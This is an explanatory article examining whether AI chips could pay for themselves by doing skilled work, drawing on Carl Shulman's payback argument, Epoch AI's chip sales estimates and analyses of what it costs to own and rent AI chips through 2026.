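# AI chip production and the economics of AI workers

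## The argument that AI workers would pay for more chips

AI chips are processors built to train and run artificial intelligence models. In 2023 Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, began arguing publicly that once such a chip could do the work of a skilled professional, its owner would earn back its price within weeks. He argued that the owner could then buy a second chip with the proceeds, and that investors who noticed would put money into chip production as fast as the industry could absorb it. Whether he is right depends on factories, electricity, wages and the market for skilled work, most of which his short calculation leaves out.

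### What the chips do

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for multiplying and adding them. An AI chip does many of these calculations at once. Leading examples are Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that counts such chips. One chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven.

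Analysts commonly compare AI chips with Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip that came out in 2022 at $34,000. To add up chips of different makes, they divide each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations (calculations on low-precision numbers) per second by the H100's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts a Google TPUv7 at about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The unit measures only peak arithmetic, so two chips with the same rating can still differ in memory and in how much useful work they do.

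Developers train a model by feeding it examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The most demanding stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Running the finished model is called inference. Shulman's argument is about inference because every further hour of work for a customer takes more chip time, whereas a developer pays for a training run once, however many customers use the model.

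Language models read and write text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. AI companies mostly charge developers by the token. Many newer models also write long reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* explains that customers pay for those hidden tokens too. A model with a lower price per token can therefore cost more per task. For example, a job that takes 200,000 tokens on a model priced at $10 per million would cost $2, but the same job would cost $4 on a model priced at $4 per million that needs a million tokens.

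An AI agent is a model plus software that lets it act, such as a web browser, a memory, or a computer it can operate. The model repeatedly makes a plan, uses a tool, reads the result and decides on the next step, with little human help. Whoever holds the model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, but each running copy needs chips, so the number of chips limits the number of AI workers.

### From chip designer to AI company

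Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design chips and send the designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips other companies have designed). TSMC prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Three other firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor. TSMC then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that memory had grown to about two thirds of the cost of a chip's components by the end of 2025.

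Finished chips go into servers in data centres, which are mostly owned by very large technology companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. OpenAI and Anthropic own little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. When a customer pays Anthropic for an hour of an agent's work, part of the money goes to a cloud company such as Amazon or Google, which pays part of it to a chip designer, which in turn pays TSMC and the memory makers. Some of the money eventually reaches ASML, whose machines are needed to make the chips.

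### The 300-hour calculation

Shulman gave the best-known version of the argument in a 2024 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do any job a person can learn.) An H100 chip cost on the order of $30,000. Millions of Americans, including managers, lawyers, doctors and software engineers, earn over $100 an hour. At that rate, 300 hours of work would pay for another H100. That would take a person working 40 hours a week seven and a half weeks, but a chip running round the clock only 12.5 days.

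He also estimated a year's earnings for an AI running on hardware as efficient as the brain. Such a system works all 8,760 hours of the year, without sleep or holidays, and at $100 an hour he put its earnings at close to a million dollars. The exact figure is $876,000, enough to buy 29 chips at $30,000 each.

Shulman had made the same calculation a year earlier on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, the chip costs "tens of thousands of dollars", does $100 of work an hour and pays for itself in a few weeks. In July 2026, Patel argued in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* that if one H100 could run a true human-level software engineer, it should rent for over $250,000 a year, 15 times the going rate. His figure is lower than Shulman's mainly because he counts one engineer's annual pay, while Shulman counts an engineer's hourly pay for every hour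 of the year. Even on Patel's figure, a $30,000 chip would pay for itself in about 44 days.

Written out in full, the calculation is

payback time in hours = P ÷ (q × p − c)

where P is the price of the chip, q the hours of skilled work it does in each hour of running, p what its owner receives for an hour of that work, and c the hourly cost of electricity, building and upkeep. Shulman's version has P at $30,000, q at 1, p at $100 and c at nothing. Leaving out c does little harm while $100 an hour is coming in. It does more harm when the other inputs are poor. Take a chip that does a tenth of a person's work, sells it at $30 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run (inputs chosen only to show how the formula behaves). The owner clears $2 an hour and waits 15,000 hours, more than 20 months.

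Shulman used the 12.5-day payback time as one of several benchmarks for how fast an economy run by machines might double, not as a forecast. If each chip's earnings really bought another chip every 12.5 days, one chip would become over 500 million within a year. He also attached the condition "if you could keep buying GPUs at those prices or lower prices" (GPU is the usual name for Nvidia's type of chip).

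He also gave reasons the price of a chip might change. It already included what he called enormous markups, caused by a jump in demand, and a share of the cost of designing the chip, which would shrink with very long production runs. Rushing production would push the price up, because chip factories normally spread the cost of their equipment over many years of output, and a company that had to recover it in one year would have to charge far more. He had told Patel that for industry in general this could multiply capital costs tenfold, and that the financial return on a machine would therefore no longer correspond to the time machines need to reproduce themselves. He said the gap between wages and chip prices leaves room for large price increases. The arithmetic supports him as far as it goes. At $300,000 a chip, with everything else unchanged, a chip would pay for itself in 3,000 hours,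 or 125 days.

### The five premises

The argument that a short payback time would lead to a boom in chip production depends on five claims, and the conclusion fails if any one of them is badly wrong.

1. A chip can run some quantity of skilled work. Read literally this is hard to deny, since a chip that drafts one usable contract a month would pass. The argument needs an actual quantity, and Shulman's was one person per chip, because he thinks an H100's computing power is close to a human brain's. He granted that the chip has less memory than a brain. Operators get round this by spreading a large model over many chips (he spoke of 1,000) and running it on a great many tasks at once, so "work per chip" is an average over a whole cluster. It is also unclear which work counts. Models do some hard tasks well and fail at some easy ones, and a chip that equals three programmers may equal no fraction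 of a surgeon. One way to fix the unit is the worker-equivalent, the amount of AI running that does as much as one full-time person on tasks the AI can do. For Shulman's purposes the premise would be false if the AI could not finish paid tasks without a person doing most of the job, or if each worker took up too much hardware. With 100 chips to a worker, $100 an hour comes to $1 per chip, and the payback time to almost three and a half years before any running costs.

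2. An hour of that work costs far less than a wage. The cost of an hour of chip time is easy to look up. One-year contracts for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from a firm that studies the chip industry. What matters here is a different quantity, the cost of getting the AI to complete, to an accepted standard, a task that takes a person an hour. That includes failed attempts and the time of whoever checks the result. If the agent uses $2.35 of chip time and a reviewer on $100 an hour spends 15 minutes on its output, the hour of work has cost $27.35, nearly all of it human. "A wage" is loose too, because employers pay taxes and benefits on top of it and because the same job pays very differently in San Francisco and in Bangalore. The premise would be false wherever checking takes about as long as doing,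 or wherever the model needs so many tokens that the chip bill approaches a salary.

3. The work still sells for a good part of the wage when there is much of it. Employers pay $100 an hour for the skilled people who exist now. Nobody has observed what they would pay if there were ten million more, a doubt Dwarkesh Podcast raises about its own figure. Both "a good part" and "much" need numbers. Economists would supply them through the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If that number is below one, sellers who put more work on the market take in less money altogether, and the premise is false in the way that hurts most, because each new chip then lowers the income of all the chips already running. Shulman gave 80,000 Hours a historical case that shows the danger. "Computer" was once a job, done by people with pencils.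 Machines now do billions of times as much of that arithmetic, and it does not bring in a billion times those people's wages, since extra sums lose their value when nothing else grows alongside them. He expects AI that can do every kind of job to escape this, because it would expand all the inputs together.

4. The profit reaches, or persuades, those who build chip factories. The two verbs describe different mechanisms. Profit can reach a factory builder as higher prices passed down the supply chain, or as direct finance: according to Epoch AI, large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, EUV machines included. Or the money can stay where it is, and the mere sight of it can convince TSMC or a memory maker that demand will last long enough to repay a new plant. Shulman's calculation does not touch on whose profit it is. A reader commenting at Dwarkesh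 Podcast put the objection well: what an engineer's work is worth and what the chip rents for are separate questions, and competition between AI companies could push the rent down and leave most of the gain with their customers. The premise would be false in that case if cheap work left too little margin to pay for expansion. It would also be false if the company in the middle that kept the profit had no wish to see more chips made, or if factory builders saw the profits, judged them temporary and stayed put.

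5. The money turns into chips quickly. A payback time of 12.5 days sets a very fast clock, and factories run on a slower one. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman for 80,000 Hours, objected that a chip factory takes many years to build. Shulman replied that makers of complicated products have expanded by 30% or 50% a year for many years running, and that AI would relieve one of the worst shortages in any expansion, trained staff. Even 50% a year is a doubling in about 20 months. So "quickly" has to mean quickly compared with something: the payback time, the present growth of the industry, or the time before a chip is obsolete. "Chips" needs a unit as well, since dollars spent, chips shipped and H100-equivalents can grow at quite different rates. If buyers with twice the money compete for a fixed supply, spending doubles and output does not change at all. That would make the premise false,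 and one stage of production that cannot expand, whether memory, packaging or lithography, is enough to bring it about.

Premises 3 and 5 are in tension. If money can be turned into chips quickly, much more AI work soon comes up for sale, which makes its price more likely to drop. If chip production grows slowly, AI work stays scarce and expensive, and the few who own chips get the short payback times that Shulman calculated. A chip that pays for itself in two weeks could therefore be a sign that production is about to grow rapidly or that it is stuck.

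## How many AI chips are made each year

Chip output, measured as the computing power of the AI chips sold, was about 20 million H100-equivalents in the year to mid-2026. The installed stock, meaning all the chips sold so far that are still usable, was about 33 million. Output has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, doubling about every nine months. That is much slower than Shulman's doubling time of 12.5 days, but much faster than the 30% to 50% annual growth he cited for makers of complicated products. Chip companies seldom publish their sales, so these figures are based on estimates, chiefly those in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database.

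### Chips, computing power, memory and money

Buyers bought about 2.7 million AI chips in the third quarter of 2025, a fifth more than a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's January 2026 count. The total computing power of the chips sold nearly tripled, from 1.4 million to 3.9 million H100-equivalents. Spending rose about 60%, from $32 billion to $51 billion in constant dollars, according to Epoch AI's chip price data. Nvidia's customers had moved from Hopper to Blackwell chips, which do about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 and cost 1.5 to 1.7 times as much.

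Memory grows at another rate, because a chipmaker can add memory without adding computing power. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, but each counts as one H100-equivalent. Bandwidth, or how fast the processor can read its memory, often matters more than memory size when running a large model. Epoch AI multiplied each quarter's shipments by each chip's bandwidth and found that total bandwidth was growing by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year.

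News reports often confuse these measures. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* put the world's total at 17.1 million GPUs by early 2026. That figure, from Stanford University's AI Index, counts H100-equivalents, as the article makes clear later.

The choice of measure also changes how large each maker looks. These are Epoch AI's January figures for the third quarter of 2025, the last complete quarter they cover, with the stock at the end of that quarter:

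| Maker | Chips sold | H100-equivalents sold | Spending | Stock in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.03 million | 2.37 million | $39.5 billion | 10.7 million |
| Google | 0.78 million | 0.80 million | $3.6 billion | 2.8 million |
| Amazon | 0.58 million | 0.39 million | $2.3 billion | 1.5 million |
| AMD | 0.11 million | 0.20 million | $2.1 billion | 1.0 million |
| Huawei | 0.20 million | 0.13 million | $3.8 billion | 0.6 million |
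| All five | 2.70 million | 3.89 million | $51 billion | 16.5 million |

Nvidia sold 38% of the chips and 61% of the computing power, and accounted for 77% of the spending. Its share of spending looks so large partly because Epoch AI values an Nvidia chip at what the customer pays, including Nvidia's profit, but a Google TPU at what Google pays its supplier, Broadcom.

### How Epoch AI estimates sales

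Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing products every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* splits that revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors, and divides each model's share by an average price to estimate how many were sold. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2024, for example, the revenue was $38.9 billion. If 80% of it came from H100s at about $30,700 each, Nvidia sold roughly a million of them.

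Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Compared with these figures, the model's estimates were about 8% too high for Hopper, at 4.3 million, and about 15% too low for Blackwell, at 2.5 million.

The other makers disclose less. For Google, Epoch AI estimates how much of Broadcom's AI revenue comes from TPUs, then divides that by a chip price estimated from component costs and Broadcom's margin. For Amazon, it relies mainly on one company statement about the Trainium2 chip, and for Huawei, on outside analysts. Epoch AI has the least confidence in its Amazon figures. That caution is justified, because the total for Trainium2 chips in the third quarter of 2025 is $2.3 billion in the January data but $1.2 billion in Epoch AI's later price data.

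In most of the 90% ranges for one type of chip in a single quarter, the top is about twice the bottom. The ranges can be wider for new products. For example, Google took between 24,000 and 78,000 TPU v7 chips in that same quarter. The world total is more certain than its parts because independent errors partly cancel, but an error in the price assumed for all Blackwell chips would carry through to the total.

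The counts leave out chips from smaller makers such as Cerebras and Groq, and those that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves. They also don't subtract chips that have been retired, though this matters little while output grows so fast. If sales grow 2.5-fold each year, 60% of all chips ever sold were sold in the last twelve months.

The H100-equivalent does not account for memory, the links between chips, or how well the software works. According to Epoch AI, the conversion is most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit.

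Chips also take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running by then if chips are switched on three months after sale, or about 12 million if it takes six months.

### Output and stock up to 2026

The quarterly estimates add up to 1.3 million H100-equivalents sold in 2023 and 5.3 million in 2024. According to Epoch AI, output grew by a factor of 2.7 in 2025, which brings that year's total to about 14 million.

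Totals for 2026 have to be estimated from growth rates. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of all chips sold to date grew by a factor of 2.6 between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. It started that year at 12.6 million H100-equivalents, so it must have reached about 33 million by the end. The difference is the 20 million a year given above. About 13 million of that was sold in the first half of 2026, or more than 6 million a quarter. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about as much as the industry sold every three weeks in early 2026.

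The newest figure for any maker is for Google's TPUs, of which Broadcom shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments. A year earlier, Google received almost as many chips, 780,000, but they had well under half the computing power. By mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up half the world's installed computing power.

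### How fast output is growing

The rate of 2.5 times a year comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* and covers the period since 2024. Growth was faster in 2023, after ChatGPT had set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100. Quarterly sales rose about sixfold, from 91,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2022 to 534,000 a year later.

In January 2026 Epoch AI still estimated growth of 3.3 times a year, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. It had fitted a single trend line to every quarter since 2022, which averaged the surge of 2023 with the slower growth that followed. The October estimate of 2.5 times a year excludes the 2023 surge.

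A gap in the early data probably pushed the January figure up as well. The records for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024, so their sales appear to jump from zero in the first quarter of that year. Epoch AI judged the effect minimal, reasoning that these makers had less than 10% of production at the time, but in its own table they account for about 25% of the computing power sold that quarter. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, sales grew 2.9 times counting only Nvidia and Google, and 3.6 times counting all five makers.

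It is hard to tell whether growth has kept slowing since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence that it has, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. Broadcom had no such lull. Its AI chip revenue more than tripled in a year to $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, and it expected $21.7 billion in the next, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. An earlier Epoch AI estimate had the computing power of all installed Nvidia chips growing 2.3 times a year from 2019, so by that comparison growth of 2.5 times a year is not slow, and 2023 was unusually fast.

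The stock of AI chips follows sales with a delay. It tripled in 2025 and grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to mid-2026, so it is now growing at nearly the same rate as sales.

### Capacity for running agents

The number of agents' requests a chip can serve at once is a closer measure of how many AI workers it could run than its peak arithmetic speed. Epoch AI published an index of this number in November 2026. By that index, the world's capacity grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, while computing power grew 2.6 times.

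*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the total capacity of AI chips grew 4.6 times in a year, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1. The index assumes an agent that already has 262,000 tokens of context in memory and adds about 1,000 with each request. Performance under that load depends on memory size, memory speed and the links between chips, as well as on arithmetic. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, scores eight times as high as the H200, although it does only about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations. Blackwell chips therefore provided 73% of the world's agent capacity in mid-2026, but half of its computing power.

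These are calculated capacities, and real ones can be much lower. When Epoch AI tested the index on the model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the calculated output. The growth rate would be the same if every chip fell short by half, but the index does not account for the maturity of each chip's software, which differs between makers and improves over a chip's life.

The 4.6-fold growth is also unlikely to last. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, and the total stock cannot keep growing at a faster rate than the additions to it. Nvidia's next generation of chips will also be a smaller improvement than the last, as one Rubin chip equals about 2.2 GB300s by the same index.

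### Growth in spending and in performance per dollar

Output grows because buyers spend more and because each dollar buys more computing power. Since 2023 the computing power a dollar buys has risen 1.49 times a year, by Epoch AI's estimate. Dividing the growth of output by this figure gives the growth of real spending on chips:

2.5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 1.7 times a year

The 90% range for growth in performance per dollar is 1.36 to 1.66 times a year, which implies that spending grows by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 a year. Direct figures fall inside that range. Quarterly spending adds up to about $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, an increase by a factor of 1.6, and the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year.

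The division is still rough. The price trend covers 2023 to 2025, while the output trend covers 2024 to 2026. The price trend also reflects the GB300's speed at lower precision, which the H100-equivalent does not. Performance per dollar moves in jumps, too. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell.

If spending stopped growing, output would still rise by about half each year as long as chips kept improving at that average pace.

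### When AI runs out of other products' wafers

Dwarkesh Patel started from growth of three times a year and split it by physical source in a July 2026 post on the price of computing power, which he gave himself two hours to write. He attributed a factor of 1.4 to better chips, 1.2 to new factories, and 1.8 to AI taking over wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are printed) that would otherwise have gone into phones and other devices. The three factors multiply to 3.02.

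Chips can keep improving and companies can keep building factories, but AI cannot take more than all of the wafers. Patel expects its share of TSMC's N3 process, one of the most advanced, to go from 60% to 86% by the end of 2027. Suppose that takes one year. The gain from reallocation is then 86 ÷ 60, or 1.43, and total growth is already down to 1.4 × 1.2 × 1.43 = 2.4. Going from 86% to 100% adds at most another 1.16, which makes 1.95 for that year. After that only better chips and new factories remain:

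1.4 × 1.2 = 1.68, or about 1.7 times a year

If output grows by a factor of 1.68 a year, it doubles every 16 months. The growth rate of spending calculated above is also 1.68, but this is a coincidence. Over five years, output would grow thirteenfold at this rate, compared with almost a hundredfold at a factor of 2.5 a year.

Patel starts from a higher growth figure than Epoch AI's latest. If production really grows by a factor of 2.5 a year and his factors for better chips and new factories are right, reallocation contributes a factor of 1.5 a year instead of 1.8, and the wafers available for reallocation last somewhat longer. AI's share of N3 is also an imperfect measure, because Nvidia makes Blackwell on TSMC's older N5 process and Rubin on N3. Moving from Blackwell to Rubin therefore raises that share even if AI's total number of wafers stays the same.

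Of Patel's three factors, new factories are the closest to the industrial expansion Shulman had in mind. Patel estimates their contribution at 20% a year and expects a shortage of EUV machines to keep it at that level until at least 2030.

### How an earlier forecast turned out

Romeo Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, made a similar calculation in April 2025 for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. He expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year. He expected production to grow 1.65 times a year, held back by advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Together these would raise the world's stock about 2.25 times a year, to 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. His numbers for 2024 were estimates of the recent past, and the later ones were forecasts. Here they stand beside the totals from Epoch AI's data, in millions of H100-equivalents:

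| Year | Output, Dean | Output, Epoch AI | Stock at year end, Dean | Stock, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| 2025 | 11 | about 14 | 18 | about 20 |
| 2026 | 25 | about 13 in the first half | 40 | about 33 at mid-year |
| 2027 | 60 | | 100 | |

Dean's forecast of a 40 million stock at the end of 2026 was close, but a little low. Even if sales in the second half of the year only match those of the first, the stock will reach about 46 million. The two series count somewhat different things. For instance, Epoch AI's excludes chips sold before 2022, which helps explain why Dean's stock for 2024 is larger.

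Dean's forecast for wafers was further off. He thought AI chips would need no more than about 40% of TSMC's N5 and N3 capacity by 2027, and that wafers were very unlikely to limit production before then. Patel's 60% refers to N3 alone, so the two shares are not strictly comparable, but AI's share of leading-edge production has clearly grown faster than Dean expected. Dean and Patel nearly agree about the years after 2027. Dean expected a wafer shortage to slow the growth of production to about 1.25 times a year. Multiplied by his factor of 1.35 for better chips, that again comes to about 1.7.

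His largest error was in forecasting spending on AI data centres, which he put at $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year before the end of 2026. His figures and Epoch AI's may not cover the same items, but spending seems to have exceeded his forecast by more than chip output did.

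## What it costs to run a chip for an hour

Owning and running a GB300, the Nvidia chip on which buyers spent the most in late 2025, costs roughly $3.50 per hour of use. This chip-hour cost covers the hardware, the building, the power and the return on capital. The chip's parts alone cost about 30 cents an hour when spread over five years. On the spot market, where customers rent by the hour without a commitment, a chip of this kind cost $7.19 an hour in late November 2026. Customers who sign up for five years pay about $2.30 to $4.50 an hour.

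### What the parts of a chip cost

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon pay for memory, the processor itself, advanced packaging and smaller parts such as the circuit board. The estimated total rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI attributes about $20 billion of the increase to high-bandwidth memory. Buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, so the parts made up around 27% of the price, up from 18% in 2024.

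| | Share of parts, early 2024 | Share of parts, late 2025 | Per $100 of chip price, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% | 63% | $17 |
| Logic | 14% | 13% | $3 |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% | $4 |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% | $3 |
| Designer's margin | | | $73 |

The margin covers the designer's research, staff and profit, and includes what partners such as Broadcom keep. The last column is rough because spending includes Huawei's chips but the parts estimate does not, and because some parts bought in 2025 went into chips sold later. Memory's share is also uncertain, and could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if the errors in every estimate pushed it in the same direction.

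A GB300 sells for about $42,000, based on Epoch AI's prices. Its parts cost 27% of that, or around $11,000, which gives the 30 cents an hour. The $11,000 includes profits for TSMC and the memory makers, so the physical cost of production is lower.

### The buyer's full cost

A chip also needs a server, a network, a building and people to replace broken parts. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, put the full cost of an H100 at $1.40 an hour over five years. If the chip runs continuously, that adds up to $61,000, about twice the price of the chip. Shulman counted only the chip, which would take 12.5 days to pay for at his $100 an hour. Recovering the full $61,000 would take almost 26 days.

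The general formula is

full cost per hour = (K × a + R) ÷ H

where K is the capital spent per chip, R the yearly running costs and H the hours of use in a year. The annuity factor, a, is the fraction of the capital that the owner must pay each year to return all of it with interest by the end of the chip's life:

a = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the yearly interest rate and n is the life in years. At 8% over five years, a is 0.25, so each $1,000 of capital costs $250 a year.

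The data centre company IREN has published enough about a project for Microsoft to supply most of the inputs. *Adding It Up*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), puts the cost per megawatt of computing equipment at $14–16 million for the site and $29 million for the servers, or about $44 million together. SemiAnalysis estimates that 50 megawatts can power about 24,000 GB300s, or 480 per megawatt. If IREN's servers use GB300s at that density, K is about $92,000 per chip, with about $60,000 for the server and $31,000 for the site (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding).

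IREN borrows at 7% to 9%, so take 8%, with a life of five years. The running costs have to be assumed. Each chip's share of the site's power is about 3.3 kilowatts, including cooling, and at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour that costs $2,300 a year. Allowing the same again for staff, repairs and insurance makes R $4,600. If customers use the chip 90% of the time, H is 7,884 hours:

(92,000 × 0.2505 + 4,600) ÷ 7,884 ≈ $3.50

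About a dollar of this is the chip designer's margin. If Nvidia sold the chip for the price of its parts, the full cost would still be around $2.50 an hour.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes only what it names:

| Assumption | Full cost per hour |
|---|---|
| Five-year life, 8% interest, 90% use | $3.50 |
| Everything lasts three years | $5.10 |
| Everything lasts six years | $3.10 |
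| Chips last five years, the building 15 | $3.00 |
| 15% interest | $4.10 |
| 60% use | $5.30 |
| Servers at US list prices of late 2026 | $4.60–6.30 |
| Three-year life, 15% interest and 60% use | $8.50 |

The cost in the row for a three-year life is too high, because a building outlasts its first set of chips. If the building lasts 15 years, three-year chips cost $4.00 an hour.

An interest rate of 15% is realistic for some owners. CoreWeave, a large chip-rental company, pays 7% on nearly all of its debt because most of its customers have top credit ratings. But buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15% to 16%, according to *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026).

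Server prices may matter more than anything else in the table. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026) cites US listings of $770,000 to $1.2 million for a server with eight B300s, the version of the GB300 for ordinary servers. That is $96,000 to $150,000 per chip, compared with $60,000 in IREN's project. A company that orders $5.8 billion of servers pays less than list price, but costs have also risen. SemiAnalysis reported in 2026 that memory prices had gone up sixfold in a year.

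Electricity accounts for only 30 cents of the $3.50 an hour, so doubling its price would raise the total to $3.80. The capital costs $23,000 a year whether or not the chip runs, so a five-week delay in switching it on costs the owner about as much as a year's electricity. Owners will therefore pay well over the usual price for power that is available immediately.

As a check on these estimates, Dylan Patel said in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that AI companies usually pay $10–15 million a year for a megawatt of computing. An H100 takes about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the overheads, so a megawatt runs about 714 of them and each costs $1.60 to $2.40 an hour. That is a little above his figure of $1.40, as expected, because the price includes the owner's profit. For a GB300, at 480 per megawatt, the range is $2.40 to $3.60. The $3.50 estimate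 is near the top of that range, perhaps because it writes off the building in five years.

Spot rents are higher than either range. In mid-October 2026, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour and B300s for $7.19, which is about twice the B300's full cost.

### Why a short contract costs more

Cape Fear Advisors collected rents per megawatt from company filings and investor presentations. Dividing by 480 chips gives approximate hourly rents for a GB300:

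| Commitment | Rent per megawatt per year | Rent per GB300-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six months (CoreWeave) | about $40 million | $9.50 |
| Three years (IREN) | over $20 million | over $4.80 |
| Five years (Nvidia renting from IREN) | $18.2–18.7 million | $4.30–4.50 |
| Five years (Nscale's average) | $13.5 million | $3.20 |
| Five years (Microsoft renting from IREN) | $9.7 million | $2.30 |

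Much of the difference is probably due to contract length, but not all of it, because the companies signed these contracts at different times and for different chips, and CoreWeave does not say how it counts a megawatt. An owner who rents out chips for three months at a time has to find a new customer every three months, at whatever the price is by then. A five-year contract removes that risk, and the owner can borrow against it. IREN pays about 7% on its loans for the Microsoft project and 9% on loans for customers with weaker credit.

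Microsoft's rent is so low that IREN may need the chips to outlast the contract. If IREN pays 7% interest, is paid for every hour of the year and spreads the cost of the building over 15 years, the full cost of a chip is $2.60 an hour over a five-year life and just under $2.40 over six. Microsoft pays about a third of the cost of the chips in advance, which saves IREN some interest, but the profit on this contract still depends largely on what IREN can earn from the site and the chips after the five-year contract ends.

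Chips sometimes rent for more than the spot price. In July, Google was paying SpaceX about twice the spot price for 110,000 GB200s and GB300s, according to Dwarkesh Patel. AI companies need large, secure blocks of chips with fast connections between them, and the spot market mostly offers leftover capacity.

The going rent at any given time is also hard to determine. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found that the median advertised rate in the same October week was $3.53, 29% more than customers were paying. S&P Global Energy, which has long published reference prices for power and gas, has started daily price assessments for four Nvidia chips because buyers struggle to compare offers.

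### Rents during 2026

The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract fell from $2.70–3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 to $1.45–1.95 in October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. By April 2026 it had risen to $2.10–2.70, and H100s for rent without a contract had been sold out since February.

SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand from AI agents, above all for writing code. Supply also tightened, because server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of memory and some data centre operators delayed or dropped projects that no longer looked profitable.

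Advertised prices hardly changed during the shortage. SemiAnalysis' combined index, which gives extra weight to the largest cloud companies, was $2.82 in January and $2.80 in March, while the price of one-year contracts rose by about a third. Providers rarely change the price of chips they rent by the hour, so when demand rises, the chips usually sell out before the price goes up.

Rents rose fastest for newer chips and those with more memory. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reported that the spot rent of a B200, an earlier Blackwell chip, rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. By October, rents had risen 160% since January for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, according to data from the price tracker Ornn in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Ornn later priced an H200 at $6.53, more than twice the October rent of an H100. The two chips do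 the same number of operations per second, so customers were paying the extra for memory.

Contract rents for B300s and GB300s fell 10% in November, the first monthly drop that SemiAnalysis had recorded for many types of contract, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. Spot rents for a B300 fell from $7.72 in October to $7.19. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. NOWnews' summary of that report, *AI算力市場變天*, quotes an executive who saw some multi-year rents fall 30% to 40% within weeks. At one trading event for chip contracts, 59% of attendees wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy.

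Part of the cause may be temporary. On November 16 the US Commerce Department stopped Chinese companies from renting advanced Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, and operators in Southeast Asia began reselling chips they had intended for those customers.

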